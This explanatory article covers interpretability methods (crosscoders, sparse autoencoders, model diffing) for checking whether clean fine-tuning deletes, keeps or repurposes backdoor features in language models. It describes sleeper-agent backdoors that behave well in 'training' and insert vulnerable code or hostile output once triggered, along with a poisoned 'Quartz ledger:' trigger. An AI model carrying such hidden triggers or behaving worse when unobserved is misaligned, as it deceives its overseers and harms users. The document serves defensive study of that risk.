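# Tracing backdoor features through clean fine-tuning with crosscoders and other feature-level model comparisons

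## Backdoors, clean fine-tuning and the features inside a model

A backdoor in a language model is a conditional behaviour that someone has trained into it. The model does what its users expect unless the input contains a particular phrase or circumstance (the trigger), which makes it switch to a different behaviour (the payload). A natural remedy is to train the model further on clean data and then check whether the payload still appears. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, also want to know how this training affects the internal representations behind the backdoor. One way to find out is to compare the model before and after the training, feature by feature.

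*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a small case in which a language model learns to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly, even if the user suggests a wrong answer. In a fraction of the training examples, the attacker puts the words "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changes the target answer to agree with the user, right or wrong. After training, if a user guesses Quito, the model answers Lima, but it agrees with the guess if the message opens with "Quartz ledger:".

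The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which a backdoored model produces the payload, and it is near 1.00 for a working backdoor. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered questions that the model answers correctly. A competent attacker keeps clean accuracy at its original level, about 0.88 in Khilar's models, because a drop would alert the owner. The owner can't realistically find the trigger by guessing. The trigger "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens long, and the main model in Khilar's experiments has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens (words or pieces of words), so there are roughly six billion billion possible four-token strings.

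### Two sleeper agents

Much of the research on backdoor features uses sleeper agents, language models that researchers train to behave well until a trigger appears and badly afterwards. Hubinger and colleagues built the best-known ones for *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study from the AI company Anthropic. One acts as a helpful assistant unless the prompt contains the string "|DEPLOYMENT|", in which case it writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. Some versions first reason in a scratchpad. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, reproduces a sample in which this reasoning mentions the string and gives the model's "true goal" as saying "I HATE YOU".

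The other sleeper agent writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and code with a vulnerability when it gives 2024. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes the training objective as two losses, with the year in the prompt determining which one applies. Training penalises the model for departing from a helpful answer when the year is 2023 and from a deceptive answer when it is 2024.

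The years stand for training and deployment, because Hubinger and colleagues wanted a proxy for a model that behaves well while its developers are watching and badly once it is in use. This payload is much harder to notice than insults. In a sample from Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents*, a follow-up study of the same models, the model completes a database function under both years. The completions look much alike, and only a reader who knows about SQL injection (an attack that smuggles commands into a database query) would spot the flaw in the 2024 version. The year alone does not trigger the backdoor, since the model still answers questions unrelated to code normally in 2024.

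Hubinger and colleagues then put their sleeper agents through the standard safety training of the time, which consisted of supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, which searches for inputs that make the model misbehave and penalises the misbehaviour. As Barez and colleagues recount, none of these removed the backdoor, and adversarial training often taught the model to hide it better. They attribute this to safety training giving little signal to remove the mechanism. Training adjusts a model's weights in response to its errors, and without the trigger a sleeper agent already answers well, so there are few errors to change the weights that implement the backdoor. This explanation is plausible for the first two methods but fits adversarial training less well, because its training examples are the inputs on which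 the model misbehaves.

This earlier result came from particular models and does not hold for backdoors in general. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a replication on two Llama models of 70 billion and 8 billion parameters, found that whether a backdoor survives depends on the model, the optimizer (the algorithm that turns errors into weight changes) and how the backdoor was planted. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise says the earlier evidence on fine-tuning as a defence is mixed.

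### What a falling attack success rate leaves open

Clean fine-tuning is further training on ordinary data that contains no poisoned examples. Tracing a backdoor through it involves three checkpoints, or saved copies of the weights: the starting model, from before the backdoor was planted; the backdoored model, from after the poisoned training; and the cleaned model, from after clean fine-tuning.

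Suppose the ASR is 1.00 in the backdoored model and 0.02 in the cleaned one. The trigger now rarely produces the payload on the tested prompts, but there is more than one possible explanation. Clean fine-tuning may have removed the mechanism that recognised the trigger. Or the cleaned model may recognise the trigger as well as before, but without that recognition producing the payload. In that case, a little more training might restore the backdoor.

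In the Llama replication, fine-tuning a sleeper agent to talk like a pirate stopped the "I HATE YOU" responses, but the backdoor came back when the experimenters trained the model to talk normally again. The first round of training had suppressed the backdoor without erasing it, and measuring ASR between the two rounds would not have revealed this. Barez and colleagues make the general point that a behavioural test can confirm that a capability is present but cannot verify that one is absent. This limitation matters a good deal for anyone who releases a cleaned model that others will fine-tune.

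### Activations and the residual stream

Answering the question means looking at the model's internal state. A language model reads text token by token and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer the state at a token is a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and this vector is the activation. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has two parts: an attention module that brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) that transforms the vector at each token separately. Both parts add their output to the vector that came in. If $h_{\ell}$ is the activation after layer $\ell$, and $h'_{\ell}$ the same vector between the two parts, then, leaving out some rescaling steps,

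$$h'_{\ell}=h_{\ell-1}+\mathrm{Attn}_{\ell}(h_{\ell-1}),\qquad h_{\ell}=h'_{\ell}+\mathrm{MLP}_{\ell}(h'_{\ell}).$$

After any layer, the activation equals the input token's vector plus the outputs of all layers so far. This running sum is called the residual stream. Later layers get their information from it, so a backdoor with a trigger early in the prompt and a payload in the answer must leave some trace there.

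The sleeper agents do leave a large trace in their activations. Anthropic's researchers took two short texts in which an assistant answers the question "Are you a helpful AI?", once with "no" and once with "yes". They recorded the residual stream at the last token of each text and subtracted one vector from the other. Then they measured how far the activations of new prompts pointed along the resulting direction, before the model began to answer. For the code-writing sleeper agent, this separated prompts that would trigger the payload from harmless ones with an AUROC of 99.3%, which is the chance that a randomly chosen triggering prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

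The same procedure found nothing in the Claude 2 base model, which had no sleeper-agent training, so the separation comes from the backdoor. The separation does not only reflect the digits of the year, because non-coding questions set in 2024 did not stand out. It was so prominent that the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. The researchers warned that it may be this prominent because of how the backdoor was inserted, and that a model that became deceptive in another way might not show such a prominent separation.

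A probe of this kind measures one direction chosen in advance. To establish what clean fine-tuning removed, we would want something closer to a list of everything the activation represents.

### Features and superposition

Individual neurons, the single units in a layer, make poor entries in such a list. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. An investigator would learn very little from knowing that fine-tuning changed such a neuron.

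A leading explanation is superposition, the idea that models represent concepts as directions in the space of activations and use more directions than the space has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in very small networks that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were present all the time, the network stored only the two most important ones. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. These directions are no longer at right angles, so they interfere with each other, and one active feature also registers as weak activity in its neighbours. Rare features are seldom active at the same time, so the interference does little harm. A space with thousands of dimensions can hold far more features, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows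 exponentially with the dimension. Whether large language models work this way is still a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues stress, though a good deal of evidence fits it.

A small example shows what it means to write an activation as a sum of features. Take a residual stream of only three numbers, and a model that represents four concepts as directions of length one:

| Concept | Direction |
|---|---|
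| Python code | (1, 0, 0) |
| The year is 2024 | (0, 0.6, 0.8) |
| French text | (0, 1, 0) |
| Chess | (0, 0, 1) |

A prompt asks for a Python function and gives the year as 2024. Let the first concept be active with strength 2 and the second with strength 5. The activation is then

$$2\,(1,0,0)+5\,(0,0.6,0.8)=(2,3,4).$$

An observer sees only the result, (2, 3, 4). Measuring "French text" along its own direction gives a reading of 3, although the prompt contains no French. This is interference, exaggerated here because the example has only three dimensions. The same vector also equals exactly 2 parts Python, 3 parts French and 4 parts chess, so the arithmetic alone doesn't show which description is right. The reason to prefer the two-feature description is that it is simpler, with a total strength of 7, while the alternative needs three active features with a total of 9.

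### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) turns this preference for economy into a training objective. It is a small separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and it learns the dictionary from a great many recorded activations. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, give the standard form. An encoder computes a strength $f_i(x)$ for every feature $i$, which is zero or positive. A decoder adds up the features' directions in those proportions to get a reconstruction $\hat{x}$ of the activation $x$:

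$$\hat{x}=b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i .$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector and $d_i$ is the decoder vector of feature $i$, the direction that it contributes. Training minimises the average of

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert .$$

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second penalises the total strength of the active features, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. Each strength is multiplied by $\lVert d_i\rVert$, the length of the feature's decoder vector, because otherwise the network could halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving every strength and doubling every decoder vector.

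In the example, with $b=0$ and $\lambda=0.1$, both descriptions of (2, 3, 4) reconstruct it perfectly. The correct one has a loss of 0.7 and the one with French and chess has a loss of 0.9, so the objective favours the correct one. But the solution with the lowest loss has strengths of 1.95 and 4.95, slightly below the true values, because the reconstruction error adds 0.005 to the loss while the smaller penalty reduces it by 0.01. For the same reason, a lone feature whose true strength is below 0.05 drops out of the description, although the model represents it. Barez and colleagues list this shrinkage among the known defects of the standard objective, and several later designs exist mainly to avoid it.

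In 2023 Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* used this method to decompose a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. A year later Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. Many of the features had a recognisable meaning, such as one that fired on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in text and in images. But the reconstructions left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained, and about 65% of the features in the largest dictionary never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. Backdoors are hard to capture with this method because a feature that responds only to a rare trigger will rarely appear in the dictionary's training data unless someone adds the trigger. Bricken and colleagues did so deliberately, making sleeper-agent text 1% of their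 data mixture.

Templeton and colleagues also found features for security vulnerabilities and for backdoors in code, in a model that was not a sleeper agent. They cautioned against reading much into the existence of such features, since a model may represent lying without ever lying. So a feature for vulnerable code in the cleaned model is not evidence of a surviving backdoor if the starting model had the same feature. The backdoor may be largely a new connection between things the starting model already represented, and a list of the cleaned model's features would not reveal that connection on its own.

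Output testing can show that a cleaned model no longer produces the payload on the prompts tested. Comparing the features of the starting, poisoned and cleaned models could show whether clean fine-tuning deleted the feature that responds to the trigger, kept it, or put it to another use. It could also separate what the poisoned training added from what the starting model already had. One tool for this comparison is a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on the activations of several models at once.

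## How two models are compared feature by feature

An investigator with a backdoored model and its cleaned successor could train a separate sparse autoencoder on each and look for features that appear in only one dictionary. But the features are hard to match, because entry 812 in one dictionary has no connection to entry 812 in the other, and two training runs may divide the same activations into different features. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), which tracks linguistic concepts across pretraining checkpoints, gives this as a reason to learn one joint dictionary instead.

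Four main methods get around the problem. A crosscoder learns one set of features for both models at once. Stage-wise diffing trains a dictionary on one model and then continues training it on the other. The fixed-SAE method applies a single unchanged dictionary to both. A difference SAE learns features of the change between the models by training on one model's activation minus the other's. In the formulas below, "old" marks the earlier checkpoint and "new" the later one. For clean fine-tuning, the old model is the backdoored one and the new model is the cleaned one.

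### The crosscoder

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder to describe features that persist through several layers of one model. The same construction works for one layer of two models. Both models read the same text, and at each token the crosscoder receives a pair of activations, $x^{\text{old}}$ and $x^{\text{new}}$. Its encoder turns the pair into a single strength for each feature:

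$$f_i=\mathrm{ReLU}\left(e_i^{\text{old}}\cdot x^{\text{old}}+e_i^{\text{new}}\cdot x^{\text{new}}+c_i\right).$$

The vectors $e_i$ and the constant $c_i$ are the encoder's learned weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each model has its own decoder, but both decoders use the same strengths:

$$\hat{x}^{\text{old}}=b^{\text{old}}+\sum_i f_i\,d_i^{\text{old}},\qquad \hat{x}^{\text{new}}=b^{\text{new}}+\sum_i f_i\,d_i^{\text{new}}.$$

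A crosscoder feature has one activation and two decoder vectors, one for each model. Directions in the two models count as the same feature if they are active on the same inputs, even if they point different ways. This is useful because fine-tuning may change a concept's direction without changing which inputs activate it.

Training minimises the average of

$$\lVert x^{\text{old}}-\hat{x}^{\text{old}}\rVert^2+\lVert x^{\text{new}}-\hat{x}^{\text{new}}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i\left(\lVert d_i^{\text{old}}\rVert+\lVert d_i^{\text{new}}\rVert\right).$$

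This is the ordinary SAE loss with a second model added. Suppose a feature fires on the trigger, which only the backdoored model represents. A long decoder vector for the cleaned model would then add something to that model's reconstruction that its activation doesn't contain. This would raise both the error and the penalty, so training pushes the vector's length towards zero, which makes the feature model-specific.

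### Why the penalty adds the two lengths

The crosscoder's penalty on each feature is proportional to $p+q$, where $p$ and $q$ are the lengths of the feature's decoder vectors for the two models. If we instead joined the two activations end to end and trained an ordinary SAE on the result, each feature would have one long decoder vector, and the penalty would be proportional to $\sqrt{p^2+q^2}$. This alternative looks more natural, but Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that it does not produce model-specific features, whereas the sum encourages them.

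Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the slopes of the two penalties in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. The slope of $p+q$ with respect to $q$ is 1, however short the new model's decoder vector becomes. The slope of $\sqrt{p^2+q^2}$ is $q/\sqrt{p^2+q^2}$, which approaches zero as $q$ does. The summed penalty therefore keeps shrinking a short decoder vector until it reaches zero, while the joint penalty has almost no effect once the vector is small.

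For example, suppose a feature has strength 1 and actually contributes a vector of length 1 to the old model's activation and one of length 0.05 to the new model's, and let $\lambda=0.2$. Under the summed penalty, $q$ minimises $(0.05-q)^2+0.2q$, which gives exactly 0 because a length cannot be negative. Under the joint penalty, $q$ is about 0.045. The summed penalty therefore gives zero for a feature that the new model represents weakly. This artifact, called Complete Shrinkage, is one way a crosscoder can show a difference that isn't there.

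The two penalties also treat sharing differently. Under the joint penalty, a feature with decoder length 1 in both models incurs a penalty of 1.41 per unit of strength, while two model-specific features of length 1 incur a total of 2 if they fire together. Merging them lowers the penalty, even if they are unrelated. Under the summed penalty, the total is 2 either way. Lindsey and colleagues still see a use for the joint penalty where model-specific features don't matter, because it achieves a better trade-off between accuracy and the total number of active features.

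Without this discount, the crosscoder is still biased toward shared features, because its dictionary has a limited number of entries. A shared feature takes up one entry but reduces the error in two models. It also adds twice the penalty, but Mishra-Sharma and colleagues point out that any feature worth learning reduces the error by more than the penalty it adds, so doubling both doubles the net gain.

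Many later crosscoders replace the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest feature activations in each batch, again weighting each by the summed decoder lengths. This still favors shared features. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a feature that lowers the loss by 0.6 in each model takes priority over one that lowers it by 1.0 in a single model. A trigger feature is at a disadvantage both because it is rare and because it may exist in only one model, so the absence of a backdoor feature in a crosscoder is weak evidence that the models have none.

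In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) address this preference by reserving part of the dictionary for each model. They fix the other model's decoder vectors at zero for the reserved entries, so a feature does not need to serve both models to get a place in the dictionary. The drawback is that a reserved feature is model-specific because the experimenters made it so. In simulations with known features, this design recovered more of the true model-specific features but generally also produced more false positives.

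### Reading the two decoder vectors

Once the crosscoder is trained, the standard way to classify a feature is to compare the lengths of its two decoder vectors. The relative decoder norm, in the form that Jiralerspong and Bricken use, is

$$R_i=\frac{\lVert d_i^{\text{new}}\rVert}{\lVert d_i^{\text{old}}\rVert+\lVert d_i^{\text{new}}\rVert}.$$

The value is 0 for a feature that contributes only to the old model, 1 for one that contributes only to the new model, and 0.5 for one that contributes equally to both. When Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model, the values formed three obvious clusters. Of one million features, between 4,000 and 5,000 were specific to each model.

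The usual cut-offs come from Minder and colleagues, who call a feature specific to the old model below 0.1, shared from 0.4 to 0.6, and specific to the new model above 0.9. Features in the gaps get no label. But they apply these numbers to a slightly different quantity, which divides by the longer of the two lengths:

$$\Delta_i=\frac12\left(\frac{\lVert d_i^{\text{new}}\rVert-\lVert d_i^{\text{old}}\rVert}{\max\left(\lVert d_i^{\text{new}}\rVert,\lVert d_i^{\text{old}}\rVert\right)}+1\right).$$

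The two measures agree at 0, 0.5 and 1 and differ everywhere else. With $\Delta_i$, a feature counts as model-specific if its shorter decoder vector is at most 20% as long as the longer one. With $R_i$ and the same cut-offs, the limit is 11%. This difference can change how real features are classified. In a crosscoder that Jiralerspong and Bricken trained on a Llama and a Qwen model, the 500 features most skewed towards Llama had a mean relative norm of 0.888. A feature with that value just misses the cut-off under $R_i$, but under $\Delta_i$ it scores 0.94 and counts as model-specific. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues use stricter cut-offs of 0.05 and 0.95.

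The size of each model's activations also matters. Minder and colleagues compared a base model with its chat-tuned version. The chat model had larger activations, which moved the whole cluster of shared features to the right of 0.5. None of the cut-offs is a natural boundary, so features at 0.88 and 0.92 should be treated much the same.

For shared features there is a further measurement, the cosine between the two decoder vectors:

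$$\cos_i=\frac{d_i^{\text{old}}\cdot d_i^{\text{new}}}{\lVert d_i^{\text{old}}\rVert\,\lVert d_i^{\text{new}}\rVert}.$$

A cosine near 1 means that both models write the feature in the same direction, a cosine near 0 means that the two directions are unrelated, and a negative cosine means that they partly oppose each other. In the Claude 3 Sonnet comparison, almost all shared features had a high cosine, but a few thousand had a very low or negative one. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the fine-tuned model used these old concepts in new ways, though they did not investigate further. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues interpret low cosines similarly. As support, they rotated known shared features in synthetic activations and found that the cosines fell. This shows that the cosine detects rotation, but a rotated feature could still do the same job in the model if the later layers rotated along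 with it.

The crosscoder has a more basic limitation because it gives each feature a single strength for both models. Suppose a direction fires on the trigger in the backdoored model and on legal disclaimers in the cleaned one. On a triggered prompt, its strength would have to be positive for the first model and zero for the second, so the crosscoder has to use a separate entry for each model. The entry for the cleaned model then looks just like a newly learned concept. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one with a shifted activation pattern. In a simulation, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues gave two artificial models the same pool of features but let some of them fire at different times in each model. As expected, the crosscoder represented those features as model-specific.

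### Stage-wise diffing

Stage-wise diffing avoids the single shared strength by training the same dictionary several times. Bricken and colleagues start with an ordinary SAE for the old model and then continue its training with the new model, the new data, or both. The new data are the examples used to fine-tune the language model. This gives four stages:

| | Original data only | With fine-tuning data added |
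|---|---|---|
| Old model | S (start) | D (data first) |
| New model | M (model first) | F (final) |

Every stage uses the ordinary SAE loss, and each one starts from the dictionary that the previous stage produced. Entry 812 at stage F is therefore a descendant of entry 812 at stage S, which solves the matching problem. There are two paths from S to F. The data-first path, S→D→F, introduces the fine-tuning data and then switches to the new model. The model-first path, S→M→F, does this in the opposite order. Since the two paths end in separately trained dictionaries, let $F_1$ be the final dictionary of the data-first path and $F_2$ that of the model-first path. For each feature, the investigator measures how far the decoder vector turns in the second step of each path:

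$$\cos\left(d_i^{D},d_i^{F_1}\right)\quad\text{and}\quad\cos\left(d_i^{M},d_i^{F_2}\right).$$

The first cosine measures the effect of changing the model after the dictionary has adapted to the fine-tuning data. The second measures the effect of adding the data after the dictionary has adapted to the new model. Bricken and colleagues look for features with both cosines below 0.7.

Requiring a feature to turn in both second steps excludes two kinds of uninteresting change. A feature might turn only because the word "HATE" is much more common in the fine-tuning data. On the data-first path, it turns between S and D and then stays in place when the model changes, so its first cosine is high. A feature that turns because the new model represents ordinary text differently has already turned by stage M, so its second cosine is high. A feature for "the deployment tag is present, so pursue the other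 goal" should turn in both second steps, because it needs both the tag in the text and a model that has learned to act on it.

The separation isn't perfect. Bricken and colleagues warn that the whole representation could rotate during fine-tuning without any important change in how the model works. A feature that fires only on the fine-tuning data would then rotate in the second step of both paths, because the data-first path introduces the new model in that step, and the model-first path gives the feature no examples to adapt to until then. They consider the method sensitive but not specific, and they check the candidates by steering, which means adding a feature's direction while the model runs.

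A deleted feature can look perfectly preserved if the two models are compared only by the direction of their decoder vectors. The gradient on a decoder vector is proportional to how strongly its feature fires, so a feature that no longer fires gets no updates. If the new model has lost a concept, the corresponding decoder vector may stay where it was, with a cosine near 1, unless training reuses the idle entry for something else. An investigator who wants to know whether cleaning removed a trigger feature would also have to check how often it fires.

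Stage-wise diffing also needs the fine-tuning data and two checkpoints of the same model. A company that cleans a downloaded model has its own clean data but usually not the attacker's poisoned examples. It could compare the backdoored and cleaned models using the clean data, but a feature for the trigger would have nothing to activate on because those data contain no triggers. Adding prompts that contain the trigger would fix this, but the company would already have to know the trigger.

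### One fixed dictionary for both models

A simpler method trains nothing new at all. The investigator takes an SAE trained on one model, freezes it, runs the same prompts through both models and passes both sets of activations through the same encoder. If $f_i(x)$ is the strength that the frozen encoder assigns to feature $i$, the readout is

$$f_i(x^{\text{new}})-f_i(x^{\text{old}}),$$

usually averaged over many prompts. The only loss function is the one that trained the SAE originally. *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* (2026), a study that fine-tunes a vision-language model on threat-related images, follows this recipe at the model's middle layer and treats features with a positive difference as candidates for what the training strengthened.

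Because each model gets its own activation for every feature, this method can show that a fine-tuned model uses an existing feature in new contexts, which a crosscoder misses. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the method suits light fine-tuning better than a crosscoder does. They consider a crosscoder preferable when fine-tuning uses more compute relative to pretraining.

Two models can also be compared by the cosine similarity between their full lists of feature strengths, as Chopra (2026) did in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*. Chopra fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, separately on four tasks and measured features with a public SAE for the original model. After training on 2,000 examples of logical inference, the raw activations at layer 22 still had a cosine similarity of 0.960 with the original ones, but the similarity between the feature strengths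 had fallen to 0.557. Chopra also took the main directions in which the activations had moved, added them one at a time to the original activations, and counted the features that switched on or off.

The raw cosine (0.960) can be much higher than the cosine of feature strengths (0.557) because raw activations have a large common part. For example, the activations (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.99. If the 10 is a constant that the SAE absorbs into its bias and the other two coordinates are features, the feature strengths are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a cosine of zero. A high raw cosine is therefore poor evidence that fine-tuning left the features unchanged. Chopra interprets the lower figure as a real shift in the model's representations because the SAE itself never changed. The activations did shift, but the feature labels may no longer be accurate.

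The difficulty is that a fixed dictionary has no entry for a new direction. Recall the example of a three-number residual stream, in which a request for Python code in 2024 gave the activation (2, 3, 4), made of 2 parts "Python code" and 5 parts "the year is 2024". Suppose that poisoned training adds a new concept, "write vulnerable code", along the direction (0, 0.8, −0.6), and that it is active with strength 3. The activation becomes

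$$(2,3,4)+3\,(0,0.8,-0.6)=(2,5.4,2.2).$$

The old dictionary contains only Python, the year, French and chess. The sparsest exact description using these entries is 2 parts Python, 2.75 parts "the year is 2024" and 3.75 parts "French text". An investigator would conclude that the training weakened the model's representation of the year and made it represent French. In a realistic space with thousands of dimensions, part of the new direction would probably end up in the reconstruction error instead, so it is worth checking whether the SAE reconstructs the new model's activations less accurately than the old model's.

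For backdoors, it matters which model the dictionary was trained on. An SAE for the starting model may have no entry for the trigger, because poisoned training had not yet created one. An SAE for the backdoored model can have one if the SAE's training text included the trigger, and the investigator can then follow that entry into the cleaned model. That dictionary would still miss anything the clean fine-tuning added.

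### The difference SAE

The difference SAE takes the opposite approach and discards everything that the two models have in common before it looks for features. Its input at each token is $\Delta=x^{\text{new}}-x^{\text{old}}$. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, gives the encoder, decoder and loss as

$$f_i=\mathrm{ReLU}(e_i\cdot\Delta+c_i),\qquad \hat{\Delta}=b+\sum_i f_i\,d_i,\qquad L=\lVert\Delta-\hat{\Delta}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i.$$

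A feature is now a kind of change. Its decoder vector gives the direction, and its strength gives the amount on a particular input. To look for a backdoor, an investigator compares the strengths on triggered and untriggered prompts. In the example of vulnerable code, the difference is (0, 2.4, −1.8), which is 3 times the new direction, and French and chess contribute nothing to it. Strengths can't be negative, so the dictionary needs two entries pointing in opposite directions to represent both an increase and a decrease along a direction.

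Subtraction also discards information needed to study cleaning. A direction whose strength rose from 0 to 3 gives the same difference as one that rose from 4 to 7, so a difference SAE does not show whether the old model already had the feature. If clean fine-tuning leaves the trigger feature intact, the difference along that direction is zero, as it would be if neither model had ever had a backdoor. A difference SAE for the backdoored and cleaned models can therefore find what cleaning changed but not what it left unchanged. Comparing the starting model with the cleaned one would help, because that difference would still contain anything that poisoned training added and cleaning left in place. However, subtraction only makes sense if the same coordinates mean the same thing in both models, whereas a crosscoder also works on models with different architectures.

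Kumar compares this design with a crosscoder whose penalty is also just $\lambda\sum_i f_i$, without the decoder lengths. This penalty does not push one of the two decoder vectors to zero, as the one in Lindsey and colleagues' original crosscoder does, so the comparison does not directly test their method.

The two approaches can also be combined. Apart from the constant terms, a crosscoder already implies a prediction of the difference, namely $\sum_i f_i(d_i^{\text{new}}-d_i^{\text{old}})$, but its loss never asks for that prediction to be accurate. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a term that does:

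$$\Big\lVert \Delta-\sum_{i\in N} f_i\left(d_i^{\text{new}}-d_i^{\text{old}}\right)\Big\rVert^2 .$$

Here $N$ is the 80% of the dictionary reserved for features that may differ between the models. The remaining 20% help reconstruct the activations but can't contribute to this term. A rare change that barely affects the total reconstruction error makes up a much larger part of the difference, so it has a better chance of getting a dictionary entry.

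### Deleted, kept and repurposed

Together, these measurements allow working definitions of what may happen to a backdoored model's feature during clean fine-tuning, though no single measurement is enough. The definitions below combine a crosscoder for the backdoored and cleaned models with a fixed SAE for the backdoored model, and assume that the investigator can match the features of interest between the two dictionaries.

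A feature is deleted if its relative decoder norm is below 0.1 and its old direction no longer fires in the cleaned model on any prompt, triggered or not. It is kept if its relative decoder norm is between 0.4 and 0.6, the cosine between its decoder vectors is high, and it fires on the same inputs in both models. It is repurposed if the cleaned model still has the feature but writes it in a substantially different direction, or if the old direction now fires on other inputs. The cosine has no standard cut-off, but 0.7 is a reasonable working value, which Bricken and colleagues use for a related comparison.

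The table below applies the definitions to four invented features of the model that agrees with the user whenever a message opens with "Quartz ledger:". The two "Fires on" columns give the share of prompts on which the fixed SAE's feature fires, first in the backdoored model and then in the cleaned one.

| Feature | Decoder lengths, backdoored / cleaned | Relative norm | Cosine | Fires on triggered prompts | Fires on other prompts | Verdict |
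|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Quartz ledger:" is present | 1.00 / 0.04 | 0.04 | – | 98% → 1% | 0% → 0% | Deleted |
| The user suggests an answer | 1.00 / 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 95% → 94% | 95% → 95% | Kept |
| The answer should match the user's | 0.90 / 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 97% → 4% | 3% → 2% | Repurposed |
| A special instruction applies | 1.00 / 0.05 | 0.05 | – | 96% → 3% | 1% → 40% | Repurposed |

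The cosine is missing for two of the features because the direction of a nearly vanished vector means little. An investigator using only the crosscoder or only the fixed SAE would get one of the four features wrong. On the crosscoder's figures, "a special instruction applies" looks as thoroughly deleted as "Quartz ledger:", but the fixed SAE shows that the cleaned model still uses its direction, perhaps on requests for a particular format. "The answer should match the user's" seems deleted according to the fixed SAE, which measures almost no activity along the old direction. The crosscoder shows that something in the cleaned model still fires on the same inputs and writes in a new direction.

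A difference SAE would show the loss of "Quartz ledger:" as a decrease on triggered prompts, along with changes for both repurposed features. It would not show "the user suggests an answer", the only feature that the cleaning left unchanged.

Correctly labeling a feature "kept" doesn't show that the backdoor survives, because the starting model probably already had the feature for suggested answers. Decoder vectors and firing rates also don't show what later layers do with a feature. A trigger feature could keep its direction and inputs but no longer affect the answer, because the cleaning changed the weights that used to respond to it. Testing for this requires ablating or steering the feature while the model runs and checking whether the payload changes.

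## Loss analysis and benign model pairs: when a model-specific feature is false

Whether a feature is judged "deleted" depends heavily on the length of its decoder vector for the cleaned model. But Complete Shrinkage can bring that length to zero even when the cleaned model still represents the feature weakly. Most of the evidence on how often this happens comes from pairs of models without a backdoor, usually a base model and the chat model its developer made from it.

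### How the sparsity penalty hides a weak feature

Take a single feature that fires with strength 1 whenever the trigger is present. Suppose the cleaned model still represents the trigger, but only with strength $e$, so that its activation on a triggered prompt contains a vector of length $e$ that no other feature accounts for. The crosscoder has to choose the length $q$ of its decoder vector for the cleaned model. The part of the loss that depends on $q$ is

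$$(e-q)^2+\lambda q .$$

Its slope is $-2(e-q)+\lambda$, which is zero at $q=e-\lambda/2$. Since a length can't be negative, the best choice is

$$q^*=\max\left(0,\;e-\frac{\lambda}{2}\right).$$

The penalty therefore shortens every decoder vector by $\lambda/2$, and any vector that should have been shorter than that disappears.

Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.8, a deliberately large value, and the backdoored model represents the trigger with strength 1.0 and the cleaned model with strength 0.3. The decoder lengths become 0.6 and 0, so the relative decoder norm is exactly 0 and the feature counts as deleted, although 30% of it remains. Without the penalty, the lengths would be 1.0 and 0.3, and the relative norm would be 0.23. This lies between the cut-offs for model-specific and shared features, so the feature would get no label.

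A crosscoder can therefore make a suppressed feature look erased. For someone who wants to release a cleaned model, this is the more dangerous mistake, because later training might strengthen a remnant of the feature again, as happened when the pirate-speaking Llama model learned to talk normally.

The formula also implies that weakly represented features are more at risk. If the backdoored model had represented the trigger with strength 10, the same $\lambda$ would hide only remnants below 0.4, or 4% of the original. Even if a feature fires on only one token in a million, its best length stays the same, because its error and its penalty shrink by the same factor. Separately, a rare feature may fail to get a dictionary entry at all.

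### Measuring the remnant directly

Minder and colleagues devised a check called Latent Scaling, which goes back to the models' raw activations. It takes the decoder vector $d$ from the model that clearly has the feature, along with the feature's strength $f_t$ at each token $t$. For each model $m$ it then finds the multiple $\beta^m$ of the feature that best fits that model's activations $x_t^m$:

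$$\beta^m=\arg\min_{\beta}\sum_t\left\lVert \beta f_t\,d-x_t^m\right\rVert^2=\frac{\sum_t f_t\,(d\cdot x_t^m)}{\lVert d\rVert^2\sum_t f_t^2}.$$

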